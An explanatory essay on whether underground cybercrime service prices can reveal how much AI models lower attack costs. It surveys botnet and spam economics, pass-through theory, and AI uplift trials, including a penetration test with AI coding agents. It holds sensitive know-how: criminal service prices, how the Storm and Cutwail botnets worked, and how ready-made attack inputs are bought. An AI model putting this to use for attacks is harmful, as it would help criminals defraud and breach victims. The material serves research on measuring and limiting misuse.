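# Using criminal service market prices to estimate real-world uplift from AI models

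## Attack services, their markets and the meaning of uplift

In cybercrime as a service, specialists sell other criminals tools, labour and access. A buyer can rent a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails, or buy access to a company's network, a batch of fake accounts, or malicious software with customer support. Sellers advertise in underground markets (forums, websites and chat channels) and often list prices. Researchers have collected those prices since the 2000s, mostly to learn how online crime makes money and which defences disrupt it. Governments and AI developers now want to know how much cheaper attacks become with AI models, which can write code, compose messages and look for weaknesses in software. The same prices might help answer this, because a large saving should have some effect on what criminals charge one another.

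### How cybercrime became a trade

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe the 1980s and early 1990s as a time of individual experiment, when a few fairly skilled people met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks. The web brought larger communities that worked more like a craft, in which beginners ran tools others had written and only gradually learned how they worked. Because the tools were awkward to use, some people began selling help with configuring them. Producers eventually found that they earned more by bundling the tool with the help and selling access to both, so buyers no longer had to own or understand the tool.

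Spam also came to be divided among specialists. In the 1990s, a spammer collected the addresses, sent the mail, built the shop, stocked the goods, took the payments and dealt with the customers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on the underground economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, contrasts this with a spammer who wants to sell replica handbags to Twitter users and owns almost nothing. The spammer starts by buying fake accounts from a merchant. The merchant's own suppliers rent out proxies (which disguise where traffic comes from), employ people to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups) and receive text-message codes on foreign SIM cards. The spammer uses the accounts to post links to a shop, whose web address and hosting come from other suppliers. The shop belongs to an affiliate programme,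 a business that handles everything except finding customers. It takes the order, charges the card, has a manufacturer ship the bag and pays the spammer a commission.

Economists would call this sequence, from tools to payment, a value chain. Some of its links have known prices. Thomas and colleagues put the usual commission for spam affiliates at 30 to 50 per cent and the price of a typical replica luxury item at $200, so an affiliate would earn $60 to $100 per sale. Twitter accounts cost $1 to $20 per thousand, so the commission from one sale paid for at least 3,000 accounts. It is much harder to find out how many accounts, posts and clicks it took to get that sale.

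Supplying accounts has since become an industry. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a network of seven Latvians, arrested in October 2025, who ran at least 1,200 SIM boxes, which each hold many SIM cards. They had 40,000 active cards, with numbers registered to people from over 80 countries, and their service had helped create more than 49 million online accounts.

The people seem to have specialised along with the products. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted them into six stages, from technical tools to money laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6 per cent posted in only one stage. This is consistent with the other evidence of a division of labour, but it is weaker support than it looks, because many of these accounts posted briefly and never returned, and people who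 write about laundering may not do it themselves.

Not every criminal buys these services, however. Thomas and colleagues did not establish how widely criminals used them, and warned that researchers cannot observe cautious criminals who avoid forums or groups that do everything in-house. Europol makes a similar point about the closed groups in ransomware, the business of locking or stealing data and demanding payment. These groups write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves, so they appear less often in seized or leaked records.

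### Profit centres and support centres

Thomas and colleagues sort the underground economy into two kinds of business. Profit centres take money from victims and institutions outside that economy, through schemes such as the handbag shop, fake anti-virus software, advertising fraud and theft from bank accounts. Support centres sell other criminals inputs such as infected computers, solved CAPTCHAs or fake accounts. According to the survey, these inputs have no credible lawful use, so support centres ultimately depend on the money that profit centres bring in.

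The division matters for price-based estimates because support centres publish most of the prices. The survey lists prices for a thousand infected computers: $100 to $180 in the United States or Britain, and under $10 outside Europe and those two countries. Profit centres have revenue rather than published prices, and researchers see it mainly when somebody leaks or seizes the accounts. Of the eleven revenue estimates that Thomas and colleagues gathered, seven came from law enforcement, and the methods behind them are unknown. If a fraudster uses a model to write better messages to victims, the improvement is to a profit centre and won't appear in any price list. Market prices are therefore more useful for detecting uplift among people who sell inputs than among people who rob the public directly.

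Some services, such as ransomware platforms, fall between the two. These platforms supply affiliates with malware, negotiation services and sites for publishing stolen data, and take a percentage of each ransom. Europol reports that affiliates of one leading platform, Qilin, keep 80 to 85 per cent. The amount an affiliate pays therefore rises and falls with the size of the ransoms, even when the advertised terms stay the same.

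### What uplift is measured against

Uplift is the extra success, speed or saving that an attacker gains from an AI model, compared with what the same attacker could have done with the best tools available if the model had not existed.

The best alternative to using a model is often to buy the attack. In the survey's price list, a subscription to a modest denial-of-service attack cost $10 a month. A model that taught a novice to build the equivalent would save the novice only about $10 a month, plus the trouble of finding an honest seller, even if the demonstration was striking. Let *c*₀ be the lowest cost of getting an attack done without the model and *c*₁ the lowest cost with it, so that the saving is *c*₀ − *c*₁. When an attack is on sale, *c*₀ cannot be higher than the full cost of buying it, which therefore limits what AI can save a customer. For the seller, *c*₀ is the cost of producing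 the service, so the possible saving differs. Consistent with the limit for customers, Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users on the forums got little out of AI coding tools compared with the pre-made scripts already in circulation.

People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used the term for the difference between one version of a model and the next. A new model may help an attacker more than its predecessor did, but no more than ordinary software does.

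Two other definitions are closer to economics. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as the risk with an AI assistant in use minus the risk that existed without it. It bases its estimates on how much time an attack would take and how many novices would be willing to spend that time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits uplift into a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach richer and better-defended victims. These effects need not all move prices in the same direction. A seller whose attacks work more often, or on harder targets, may well charge more.

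Which model the attacker has also matters. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and users normally reach it through its developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests, monitor use and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters have been published by its developer, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it without those safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its tests. In its 2026 report, AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps made by two frontier models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A criminal may have to buy access to a frontier model from someone else, whereas an open-weight model can lower a seller's costs without any transaction that an outsider could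 see.

### From test scores to actual crime

Most evidence about AI and attacks comes from tests of the model alone. AISI, for instance, has models carry out an attack from beginning to end on simulated networks. These networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A good score shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not whether a person could have done the same without the model, or whether a person using the model would do better than the model alone.

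A controlled trial can measure uplift by giving some people the model and withholding it from others. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for an authorised attack on a test network, matched them in 20 pairs by experience, and let one member of each pair use an AI coding agent. After eight hours, the average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without. Of the participants with AI, 65 per cent got past the outward-facing machines and into the internal network, compared with 15 per cent of those without. The agent working by itself scored 76, above both averages, but never got into the internal network, so its score alone would have been a poor guide to what people could do with it.

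Test results can also overstate the uplift found in a trial, as they did in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Their tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of the day, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody received protocols or technical instruction. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

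The trial does not rule out an effect, because so few people finished in either group that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI got further through nearly every stage that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74, a mild hindrance, to 2.62. The gains look far larger on computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists one in which 57 novices became 4.16 times as accurate with AI.

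The laboratory trial carefully measured whether access to mid-2025 models helped isolated beginners with set tasks in a fixed period. Participants were given an equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain materials or set up the premises. They did the steps separately and never had to combine them into one project. Newer models, and novices with more practice in using them, might do better. Because the classifiers were off, the trial also could not measure how much safeguards would have hindered participants.

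For a study of markets, the most important omission is that participants could not hire help. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and barred participants from posting questions online, which was sensible for their purpose, but a cybercriminal without an AI model could still buy criminal services. The people in the penetration test likewise had to get into the network themselves, whereas a real intruder might have bought initial access from a broker.

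Neither kind of experiment therefore measures changes in actual crime, and early evidence of such changes is modest. In a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, Hughes and colleagues found AI in use for some high-volume fraud and bot accounts but little sign of wider disruption. Sundriyal and colleagues found that AI use on Dread was widespread in communities that share knowledge but largely absent from those concerned with forged documents, bank fraud and laundering. Both studies used material from before the stronger frontier models of spring 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effects of those models.

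### Why prices, and what they would have to show

Prices appeal to researchers because they come from actual crime, and sellers post many of them where others can read them. According to Europol, the dark-web market BlackOps opened in July 2025 with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Unlike people answering an opinion survey, sellers also have money at stake, since they lose customers if they ask too much and income if they ask too little.

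Official statistics are of limited help in estimating uplift. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of over 22,000 complaints involving AI-enabled fraud, with losses above $893 million. This count depends on someone recognising that AI was involved, and it doesn't show how many of the frauds would have happened without AI.

Prices are also hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues found that the main CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 to $2 per thousand while others asked upwards of $20, and they warned that many underground shops were scams or wildly overpriced. Buyers may never have paid the advertised prices. Markets can close without warning, often because administrators have stolen customers' money, and these closures can cut a price series short. Prices also depend on more than technology. Thomas and Bursztein (2015), in *New research*, put 1,000 Google accounts at about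 $170 and 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs at $1, and attributed such costs to social and economic conditions as well as to technical, legal and police action.

A fall in the price of an attack service after a powerful model appears is evidence of uplift only if the model cut the seller's costs and the seller passed on some of the saving. The service must also be as good as before, and buyers must be paying close to the advertised price. The researcher has to rule out other causes of price changes, such as police raids, new defences and a drop in demand. The attackers who gained most from AI must still be buying the service, because those who start doing the job themselves disappear from the data. A flat price is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that AI changed nothing or that sellers kept the whole saving.

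## How cheaper attacks change prices

How much of a saving sellers keep depends on what else the price has to cover and how hard their rivals press them. Someone who sells malware has to recover the cost of making it. They also want something for the risk of arrest or fraud, and they add whatever profit the competition leaves room for:

price = production cost + compensation for risk + markup

AI models most directly affect production cost. If production is a small part of the price, even a large technical saving will barely change the price.

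### What a price pays for

Economists have studied this most closely in drug markets. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, break down the cost of cocaine sold in the United States in 1990. The wholesale price in Colombia made up 1 per cent, retail labour 13 per cent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 per cent, and compensation for physical danger 33 per cent. Much of the remainder also reflected risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for under $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the way. Eliminating the entire cost of growing and refining cocaine would have saved about 1 per cent of the street price.

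Reuter and Kleiman argued in 1986 that drug dealers, like miners and deep-sea divers, expect extra pay for dangerous work, so enforcement acts much like a tax that they pass on to users. Online crime involves less violence, so risk must make up a different share of the price, but anyone inferring costs from prices still has to allow for it. If police arrest several booter operators, the remaining operators may charge more even though their software has become cheaper to write.

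Fraud between criminals also adds to costs. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio examined chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and hacking tools. "Rippers" on these channels took payment and delivered nothing, which Herley and Florêncio compare to a tax on every transaction. If a tool is advertised at $100 and one seller in three is a ripper, a buyer spends an average of $150 for each tool that arrives.

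Enough uncertainty of this kind can stop trade altogether, as the economist George Akerlof showed with used cars. In Herley and Florêncio's version, the quality of goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above *q* for an item of quality *q*, and a buyer will pay up to 1.5*q*. If both could see the quality, every item would sell. If only the seller can see it, then at any price *p* sellers offer only items of quality below *p*. The average quality is then *p*/2, and the average item is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*, whatever *p* is. Herley and Florêncio conclude that serious criminals deal repeatedly with partners they know, and that open channels mostly attract newcomers and the people who cheat them. A better AI model does not solve this problem for an honest seller, who still has to convince strangers that the product works.

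Drug prices also show that a short price series can mislead. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, was only a quarter as high. They still believe that risk raises prices on average in the long run, but accept that other forces, such as the growth of a mass market, can outweigh it for years. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, describes Reuter's repeated warnings that hidden markets are opaque and that findings from one setting may not hold in another. Powerful AI models have been around for only a few years, much less than the two decades over which cocaine prices fell while the risk to sellers apparently rose.

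### How much of a saving reaches the buyer

Pass-through is the share of a change in a seller's costs that reaches the buyer's price. If costs fall by $10 and the price falls by $4, pass-through is 40 per cent. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, starts from perfect competition, where no seller is large enough to influence the price. When every seller's costs change together,

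pass-through = 1 / (1 + *D*/*S*)

where *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *S* is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer. If each additional unit costs the same to supply, competing sellers will provide any amount at that cost. *S* is then infinite and pass-through is 100 per cent. Anyone who tried to keep part of the saving would lose their customers to a cheaper rival.

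A monopolist keeps more of a cost saving than competing sellers do. Suppose demand is a straight line, *p* = *a* − *bq*, where *q* is the quantity sold, and each unit costs *c* to supply. The monopolist's profit is (*a* − *bq* − *c*)*q*, which is highest when *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*). The price at that quantity is (*a* + *c*)/2, so a $10 fall in cost lowers the price by $5. The monopolist could sell more by cutting the price further, but would have to give the same discount to everyone who was already willing to pay the higher price. If *n* identical sellers each decide how much to supply, under the same assumptions the price falls by *n*/(*n* + 1) of the fall in cost, which is two-thirds for two sellers and 90 per cent for nine.

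The range from half to all is only a benchmark, and pass-through can fall outside it depending on how customers' sensitivity to price changes along the demand curve. If a 1 per cent price rise always cuts a monopolist's sales by 2 per cent, the most profitable price is twice the unit cost, so a $1 saving lowers the price by $2. Pass-through is lower when each extra unit costs more than the last. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz 2019) shows that competition, which usually raises pass-through, can then reduce it. If demand is a straight line, a 1 per cent price rise at the current price cuts sales by 2 per cent, and the cost of an extra unit rises by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent of additional output, the paper's formula gives pass-through of 20 per cent under perfect competition and 25 per cent under monopoly. A criminal service could easily face rising unit costs if its operator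 answers every customer personally or has a limited stock of infected computers, so even a crowded market may not pass on most of what AI saves.

The effect on prices also depends on who has the model. Under perfect competition, a cost saving available to only one seller does not change the market price, so that seller earns more. If only a few malware developers get access to a frontier model, they can profit for some time while prices stay the same. An open-weight model that everyone can run is closer to the industry-wide change in the formula.

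The formulas concern the cost of supplying one more unit, but much of the cost of software comes before the first sale. A developer who spends three months on a piece of malware can then copy it for almost nothing. If AI cuts the three months to one, the next copy costs the same as before, so the developer has no immediate reason to charge less. RBB Economics notes that in a competitive market, a change in fixed costs affects supply only if it changes the number of firms. The saving might therefore attract new sellers first, and lower prices only once they start to compete.

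A saving can shrink further at each step of the value chain. Economists multiply the pass-through rates at each step to find how much of a supplier's saving reaches the final customer. If a developer passes on half of a saving and a reseller passes on half of that, the customer gets a quarter.

When a drug's import price rises, the percentage change in its street price depends on whether dealers' other costs rise with it. Caulkins and Reuter imagine heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the American border and $500,000 on the street. If the border price rises to $75,000 and dealers simply add the extra cost, the street price rises by about $25,000, or 5 per cent. But some of a dealer's costs, such as theft by employees, grow with the value of the drugs. If all of them did, the street price would rise by the full 50 per cent. Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s were closer to this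 proportional pattern, although Caulkins and Reuter note that a common cause may have lowered both the border and street prices. Among cybercriminals, proportional fees are normal in ransomware, while a booter subscription is a fixed sum, so the same saving on an input could affect the two quite differently.

### Make or buy

Pass-through describes what happens to customers who stay in the market, but a customer with a capable AI model may no longer need a seller. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has its own costs, and that firms do better to do the work themselves when those costs are high or uncertain. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) applies later versions of this idea to cybercrime. Standard products that people need often, such as denial-of-service attacks, suit anonymous markets because suppliers are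 much alike and a dissatisfied buyer can switch. Custom malware is poorly suited to these markets because the buyer has to explain the job and trust the developer, so criminals are more likely to write it themselves or order it from someone they know.

A criminal will buy an input if its price plus the trouble of buying it is less than the cost of making it. Suppose a ready-made copy of a bank's login page sells for $100, finding an honest seller and risking fraud add the equivalent of $30, and building the page would take work worth $200. The criminal buys the page, at a total cost of $130. If an AI model then reduces the work to $90, the criminal will pay at most $60 for the page, since the $30 of trouble remains. A seller who needs $70 to cover production and risk will not accept that, so the trade ends. The criminal's uplift is $40, the difference between the $130 cost of buying and the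 $90 cost of building. This uplift does not appear in any price, and the last advertised price may still be $100.

Something similar happened to a legal but disreputable trade in Kenya, where thousands of people wrote essays for foreign students. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI砸碎非洲“铁饭碗”* (2026), retells a *New York Times* feature about one of them, Teresios Bundi, who earned $7 for his first two-page essay and later ran a business that charged $40 to $70 a paper. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, students could get essays from it instead. Pay and orders fell, and the trade shrank to almost nothing. But AI also cut sellers' costs. Gizmodo's *Spare a Thought for the Kenyan Essay Writers*, which draws on the same feature, mentions another writer who said her business was as good as ever because she used AI for first drafts and could take on more work.

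Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* cites web-traffic figures collected by Joseph Thibault, in which visits to essay-writing companies declined significantly but the companies survived, while traffic to AI writing services for students jumped. Plagiarism Today's *What is Next for Essay Mills?* (2023) had predicted that essay-writing companies would leave cheap, routine essays to AI, turn to theses and dissertations, and eventually raise their prices.

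If AI mainly replaces the cheaper services in a market, the average price can rise even though no seller has changed a price. Suppose a market sells 90 essays at $50 and 10 dissertations at $1,000, for an average of $145. If 80 of the essay buyers switch to a chatbot, the average rises to $525 while the number of sales falls by four-fifths.

Attackers may not leave paid services as readily as students did. They have had free alternatives for longer, in the scripts that circulate on forums, and an attack usually needs more than a text or a program. Hughes and colleagues also found that newcomers to hacking forums valued the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge, and an AI model doesn't replace company or belonging. But those who did take up AI mostly used ordinary commercial products rather than tools built for crime, so part of the shift towards attackers making things themselves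 doesn't appear in criminal listings. Open-weight models have since gained on the frontier, which makes that shift easier. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) cited researchers who said that hackers were also growing more comfortable with AI in their existing routines.

### Four effects on a market

Price and volume normally move in opposite directions when sellers' costs change, because a cheaper service attracts more buyers, and in the same direction when demand changes. The table applies this to four things AI might do, with everything else held constant.

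| What AI does | Price | Volume sold | Number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts sellers' costs | Falls | Rises | Rises if it is easier to start; may fall if the largest sellers gain most |
| Lets buyers do the job themselves | Usually falls, but the average can rise if only expensive work remains | Falls | Falls |
| Raises demand for a complementary input | Rises, unless suppliers can easily expand | Rises | Rises |
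| Strengthens defences | Rises for a product that works; the asking price may fall if the product fails more often | Falls | Falls |

Suppose the price of a service drops from $100 to $80 in the year after a strong new model appears. If sales rose from 1,000 to 1,300, sellers have probably found a cheaper way to work. If sales instead fell to 400, customers have probably left. Revenue is $104,000 in the first case and $32,000 in the second. AI may have made attacks cheaper in both cases, but different people benefit, and in the shrinking market the price is a very poor measure of how much the former customers are saving.

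A rising price can also be a sign of uplift if the service is a complementary input, which people need more of when they have more of something else, as drivers need more petrol when cars get cheaper. The obvious candidate in cybercrime is cash-out, which means turning stolen data or access into money that a criminal can spend. Herley and Florêncio cite a survey by the security company Symantec that found stolen card numbers offered for between $0.50 and $12, even when the card had several thousand dollars of credit available. They infer that such goods are easy to acquire and hard to turn into money. Hughes and colleagues count cashing out, along with administration and customer management, among the main obstacles to running a larger criminal business, and van Wegberg and colleagues found that cash-out brought in more revenue than any other service in their market data. If AI helped thieves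 steal twice as many cards, the thieves would compete for the same people to empty them, and those people could charge more.

Skilled labour may be another complement. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI on others' behalf. Some of the advertisements came from recruiters who already sought coders and social engineers (people who trick others into giving up information or access) and now also wanted prompt engineers. The advertisements show demand for the skill, but not how many people are hired or what they are paid.

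AI can also raise prices by improving defences. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how language models reduce the work of reading unfamiliar code, testing it and reporting flaws, which helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it. If companies fix more flaws, a seller has to try more targets to find each one that can be breached, and will charge more for access. But if the defences work after the sale, for example by disabling accounts within a day, buyers will offer less. The asking price then falls while the quality-adjusted price, which accounts for how well and how often the product works, rises. Drug researchers make the same kind of correction when they count a $100 gram of half-pure cocaine as $200 per pure gram. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI will strengthen defences more slowly than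 attacks. Even if that is right overall, defenders could be ahead in a particular market.

Sales volumes help to separate these explanations, but not always, because several effects can occur at once. If sellers' costs fall while some buyers leave, the price drops and volume may hardly change. If costs fall while demand rises, the price may stay flat even though AI has transformed the market. A successful police operation also has much the same effects as a stronger defence, with higher prices, fewer sales and fewer sellers. Researchers therefore need to compare the affected services with ones that AI should not have affected, usually using a regression. Counts of sellers also help, though one person may trade under several names.

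### The cost of a whole campaign

A criminal who buys several inputs cares about what they cost together. If *p* is the price of an input and *q* the quantity that the campaign needs, the total cost *C* is the sum over all *k* inputs:

*C* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

cost per victim = *C* / *N*

where *N* is the number of victims who pay or lose money. An input that the criminal makes instead of buying still belongs in the sum, at the value of the time and materials it takes.

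In this invented example, a small group buys malware, initial access to some networks, help writing messages and cash-out services. AI halves the cost of the malware and cuts the cost of writing the messages by 90 per cent.

| | Before | With AI | Share of original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | $500 | $500 | 25% |
| Malware | $300 | $150 | 15% |
| Message writing | $200 | $20 | 10% |
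| Cash-out | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,670 | 100% |
| Victims | 4 | 5 | |
| Cost per victim | $500 | $334 | |

The total cost falls by 16.5 per cent, far less than the 50 and 90 per cent savings on the two inputs, because each saving counts only in proportion to the input's share of the original cost. Half of 15 per cent is 7.5 per cent, and 90 per cent of 10 per cent is 9 per cent. Even if malware and writing became free, the group would save only $500 of its $2,000, or 25 per cent. For the group to save more, AI would have to make access or cash-out cheaper, or reduce how much of them a campaign needs.

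Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a similar calculation in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger of frontier models is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on experts. They suggest tracking that cost with a "basket of cyber goods", as statisticians track inflation with a basket of household purchases. They chose seven typical kinds of attack for the basket, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To find the stages that matter most, they used records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate relative costs. They would estimate the savings by testing how quickly and how often a model completes a stage. Researchers could check those estimates against market prices for any stage that criminals buy from others.

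But even a perfect set of input prices would miss about half of the gain in the example. The cost per victim falls by 33 per cent, twice as much as the total cost, because the group now has five victims instead of four. Cheaper inputs alone would have reduced the cost per victim from $500 to $417.50, and the fifth victim reduces it by another $83.50, to $334. Counting the extra victim first would raise its share of the gain to 60 per cent, since the order affects the split. Perhaps the messages were more convincing, or the group had time to send more of them. The limit of 25 per cent does not apply to this part of the gain. If malware and writing were free and the group had six victims instead of four, the cost per victim would halve to $250.

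*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* defines an attacker's expected gain as the chance of success times the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack. AI can raise the chance of success and lower the cost. The value of the target is probably harder to change, at least in ransomware. The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* agreed strongly that the size of a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. For such crimes, counting successful attacks would capture much of what input prices leave out.

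The example also assumes that cash-out costs $1,000 however many victims there are. If the service charges $250 per victim instead, five victims bring the total to $1,920, or $384 per victim, which is only 4 per cent below the original total. The price of cash-out may also rise if other groups have become more productive too and want the same service. If a flat fee rose from $1,000 to $1,330, the total would return to $2,000, and the whole saving on malware and writing would go to the people who handle the money.

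## Adding up the cost of a whole crime: studies of spam

Researchers can rarely add up the costs of a real criminal campaign, because its operators don't share their accounts. They have come closest with spam. Between 2008 and 2012, several teams, most of them at the University of California, measured how often people bought from spammers, what it cost to send the messages, and which banks received the payments. No team followed a single campaign from start to finish, but together the studies cover most of the value chain.

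### What a message earned

Spam pays if the average message earns more than it costs to send. Let *v* be the conversion rate, which is the share of messages that lead to a sale. If the spammer earns *m* on each sale and pays *c* to send each message, then

profit per message = *vm* − *c*

Outsiders could estimate *m* from affiliate commissions and *c* from advertised prices, but *v* depended on what millions of people did with their email. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured *v* in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled by one operator).

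Most of Storm's infected computers sent spam. They fetched their instructions from the operators' servers through other infected computers acting as relays. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, let them become relays, and altered the instructions that passed through. The botnet still sent the same spam to the same people, but with links to websites the researchers had built. One was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they tried to check out, so the researchers never took their money or card details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

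The pharmacy campaign ran through the team's relays for 26 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each, which comes to $7.86 per million messages. If the spammer kept half as commission, they earned $3.93 per million. Kanich and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that spam services charged a little under $80 per million. Anyone paying that price would have lost about $76 per million messages, and would have needed a price about twenty times lower to break even.

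Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators were advertising for their own profit and paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of email providers as the messages that spread Storm itself, which only the operators had a reason to send. If so, their main expense would have been the wages of two or three good programmers. This is a problem for inferring costs from prices, because the price list alone would have suggested that one of the best-known spam campaigns of its day could not make money.

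With only 28 attempted purchases, chance alone could have produced anything from about 19 to 40. Some of those 28 people might not have completed the purchase, which would make the true rate lower. But in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, one of the researchers, gave a reason to think it was higher: filters probably blocked more of the team's links than of real spammers' links, because spammers quickly abandon blacklisted web addresses and the team kept its own for longer.

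The conversion rate also depended heavily on what the message offered. Storm spread by sending fake electronic postcards that asked people to install a program, which the team replaced with a harmless one. In one of these campaigns, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, 47 times the pharmacy's rate. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates in any other context, and the rates would be a poor guide to messages written by an AI model. The formula is more useful. Under it, doubling the conversion rate helps a spammer break even as much as halving the cost of sending, but only cheaper sending could show up in a spam service's price.

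### What it cost to send

*The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) draws on the internal records of Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5 per cent of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. In August 2010 the researchers identified 30 of its control servers and asked the hosting companies to shut them down. The companies took more than 20 offline and gave the researchers access to 16. These held the botnet's source code, an instruction manual, billions of email addresses and detailed statistics on every infected computer.

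According to the statistics, Cutwail had tried to send 1.7 trillion messages since June 2009, and mail servers had accepted 517 billion of them, or 30 per cent. The true totals were probably higher, because the team had only half to two-thirds of the active control servers. Invalid addresses caused more than half of the failures. The infected computers also lost their value quickly, because three-quarters of them were on at least one blacklist within six hours of coming online. The price of an infected computer is therefore of little use for estimating the cost of spam unless one also knows how long the computer stays useful.

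The team took its prices from a complete copy it had obtained of Spamdot, a private forum for spammers. Newcomers needed referrals from existing members, and moderators banned cheats, so Stone-Gross and colleagues believe that most of the advertised prices reflected the market, though these were asking prices and buyers may have paid different amounts.

| Input | Asking price |
|---|---|
| One million email addresses | $25 to $50 |
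| 1,000 infected computers | About $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe, $125 in the United States |
| Sending one million messages | $100 to $500 |
| Renting a botnet that can send 100 million messages a day | $10,000 a month |

A customer who used the rented botnet at full capacity would send 3 billion messages a month at $3.33 per million, which is at least thirty times cheaper than paying by the message. This is slightly less than the $3.93 per million that Storm's pharmacy spam would have earned an affiliate, so a large customer might just have broken even, while a small one would have lost heavily. The comparison is rough, because it combines two botnets observed two years apart and leaves out the cost of addresses. But it shows that a researcher who used only the per-message price would have greatly overestimated what spam cost the biggest senders.

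Customers also got very different results from the same software. The customer who rented the most copies, eight, sent an average of 2,571 messages a day from each active computer, while another with a single copy averaged 341,980. Stone-Gross and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the quality of the address lists and partly to how customers divided the work among the computers. If an AI model taught a careless customer to run a campaign as well as the best one did, the uplift would be large, but the rental price might not change.

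The team estimated that the operators spent between $1,500 and $15,000 on a recurring basis to maintain the botnet. The range depends on where the computers were. The average number online each day, 121,336, would cost about $1,600 at the Asian price and $15,200 at the American price. The team also estimated that the operators had made $1.7 million to $4.2 million in profit from spam services since June 2009. The lower figure is almost exactly what 517 billion messages would bring in at the bulk rental price, so it looks like an estimate of revenue based on advertised prices. The operators' actual profit could have been quite different.

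### From the message to the bank

Spam businesses also needed people to run the shops and take customers' money. To identify them, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 for *Click Trajectories*. Seven collections of links came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and the rest came from spam programs that the team ran in a controlled environment. Automated browsers then visited websites covering 98 per cent of the links, while other software recorded who had registered each domain (the website's name) and who hosted it.

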